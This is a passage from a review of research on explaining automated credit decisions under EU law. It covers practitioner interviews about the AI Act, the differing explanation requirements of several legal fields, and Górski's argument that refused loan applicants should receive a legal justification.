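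State and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They found participants through their own professional network, most of the experts were academics, and some questions were leading. The study also appeared shortly before the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Experts who knew that ruling might now be stricter about explanations that omit the procedure, and more favourable to DiCE because the court mentioned the effect of different data.

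### What practitioners expect from the AI Act

For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) approached 50 candidates and interviewed eight people close to the companies that have to comply. The interviews took place between December 2024 and March 2025, and all eight participants were in Europe. They included consultants, a data engineer, an account executive and two research scientists. Only one is listed as a legal expert, so the study is better evidence of how industry sees the law than of what the law requires.

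The interviewees agreed that whether an explanation is good depends on the reader and the setting. One called SHAP too technical for most end users. They complained that the AI Act does not define what counts as transparent, and that many companies lack staff who can use explanation tools properly. Several expected companies to respond with superficial explanations that satisfy the wording of the law but help nobody.

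That last prediction is plausible, because US auto lenders had not validated how they chose the reasons in their refusal letters, even though they were subject to a law much older and more specific than the AI Act. Clearer rules may therefore help less than the interviewees hope if nobody checks the explanations.

Two interviewees also said that making a model more interpretable makes it much less accurate. This is mostly wrong for credit scoring, where readable additive models are nearly as accurate as boosted trees. The belief can still do harm, because a manager who expects a large loss of accuracy may never ask for the comparison.

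The interviewees proposed rules for each sector, explanations designed around their users, and combinations of accurate models with simpler explainers. They also wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision before they rely on it. A sandbox would suit this problem well because a lender could show a regulator real draft letters and learn which fall short. Dhaini and colleagues describe their study as work in progress and plan a larger survey.

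### Different fields of law need different explanations

A company may owe explanations under several laws at once. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines European and partly German law on data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. It derives requirements for explanation methods from each field and concludes that the fields require methods with different properties.

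A company director who relies on an AI forecast has a duty to act with care, and so needs an explanation good enough to judge whether the forecast is plausible. Someone injured by a faulty product needs to know what caused one past output, and a general account of the system is not enough for that. A borrower who is refused a loan needs an explanation they can understand without an expert. SHAP values with a full record of settings might satisfy the injured person's expert witness but be useless to the borrower.

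Fresz and colleagues also found that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of these fields. They single out weaknesses in correctness, which is close to what this reference calls faithfulness, and in confidence estimates, which indicate how far to trust an explanation. The scheme of Sovrano and colleagues rates correctness but has no separate property for confidence estimates. A lender could supply a simple confidence estimate by computing an explanation many times and reporting how often each reason reached the top three. This would reveal sampling noise, but not a badly chosen reference group.

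### Whether a refused applicant is owed a justification

All the methods above try to describe how a model reached its output. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this is not enough for a consumer, and that someone refused a loan should also get a legal justification. This would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them.

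The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to give reasons that they can examine and dispute, not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. Górski extends the comparison to expert witnesses. A Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion can't simply state that the expert has decided, and a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply cite the score.

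In the running example, a technical explanation would tell the applicant about the 10-point penalty. A justification would also explain why the lender may count high debt and a short time in the job against her. It might show that past borrowers in the same position missed payments much more often. It would also have to defend the use of these data, because Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate economic information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. She could then dispute the rule itself and not only the arithmetic, which is all a filled-in points table lets her dispute.

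Górski finds support in Article 18(8) of the same directive, which covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. The data protection authorities' guidelines also support this view, since they advise controllers to explain why the data they use are pertinent. Górski also argues that the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. If so, the scores for Article 86 are of little direct use to a consumer lender, because Sovrano and colleagues did not score the directive.

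The legal case for requiring a justification has weaknesses. The directive requires an explanation but does not mention a legal justification, and Górski acknowledges that some commentators call similar readings "creative". In addition, judges must give reasons because they exercise public power, whereas private lenders are generally free to turn down business as long as they do not discriminate or break other rules. One expert whom State and colleagues interviewed said that explanations are for understanding causes, not for establishing lawfulness. Two other interviewees agreed with Górski and wanted a justification added.

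A more worrying objection to the comparison with judges is that, if the stated reasons can differ from what led to a decision, a lender could defend a refusal with respectable reasons that played no part in it. An impartial judge whose reasons can be reviewed on appeal may deserve some trust here, but the lender is a party to the dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required an account of the procedure "actually applied", which rules out such a defence. Górski relies on the earlier *SCHUFA* judgment and does not discuss this one.

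Górski can answer that a justification is meant to supplement a technical explanation. The lender would first establish which inputs lowered the score, then justify using those inputs and no others. An auditor could check the first step against the model and the second against the lender's records of past loans. This reading greatly weakens the objection, but it also greatly weakens the title's stance against explainable AI, because the justification is only as reliable as the technical explanation it depends on.

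*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) seeks a method whose explanations are closer to legal reasoning from the start. It compares well-known techniques for use in the legal system and favours, as a hypothesis, those that present explanations as arguments. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to constrain them. The rules would need to catch many mistakes, given the errors that language models made when they put SHAP values into prose.
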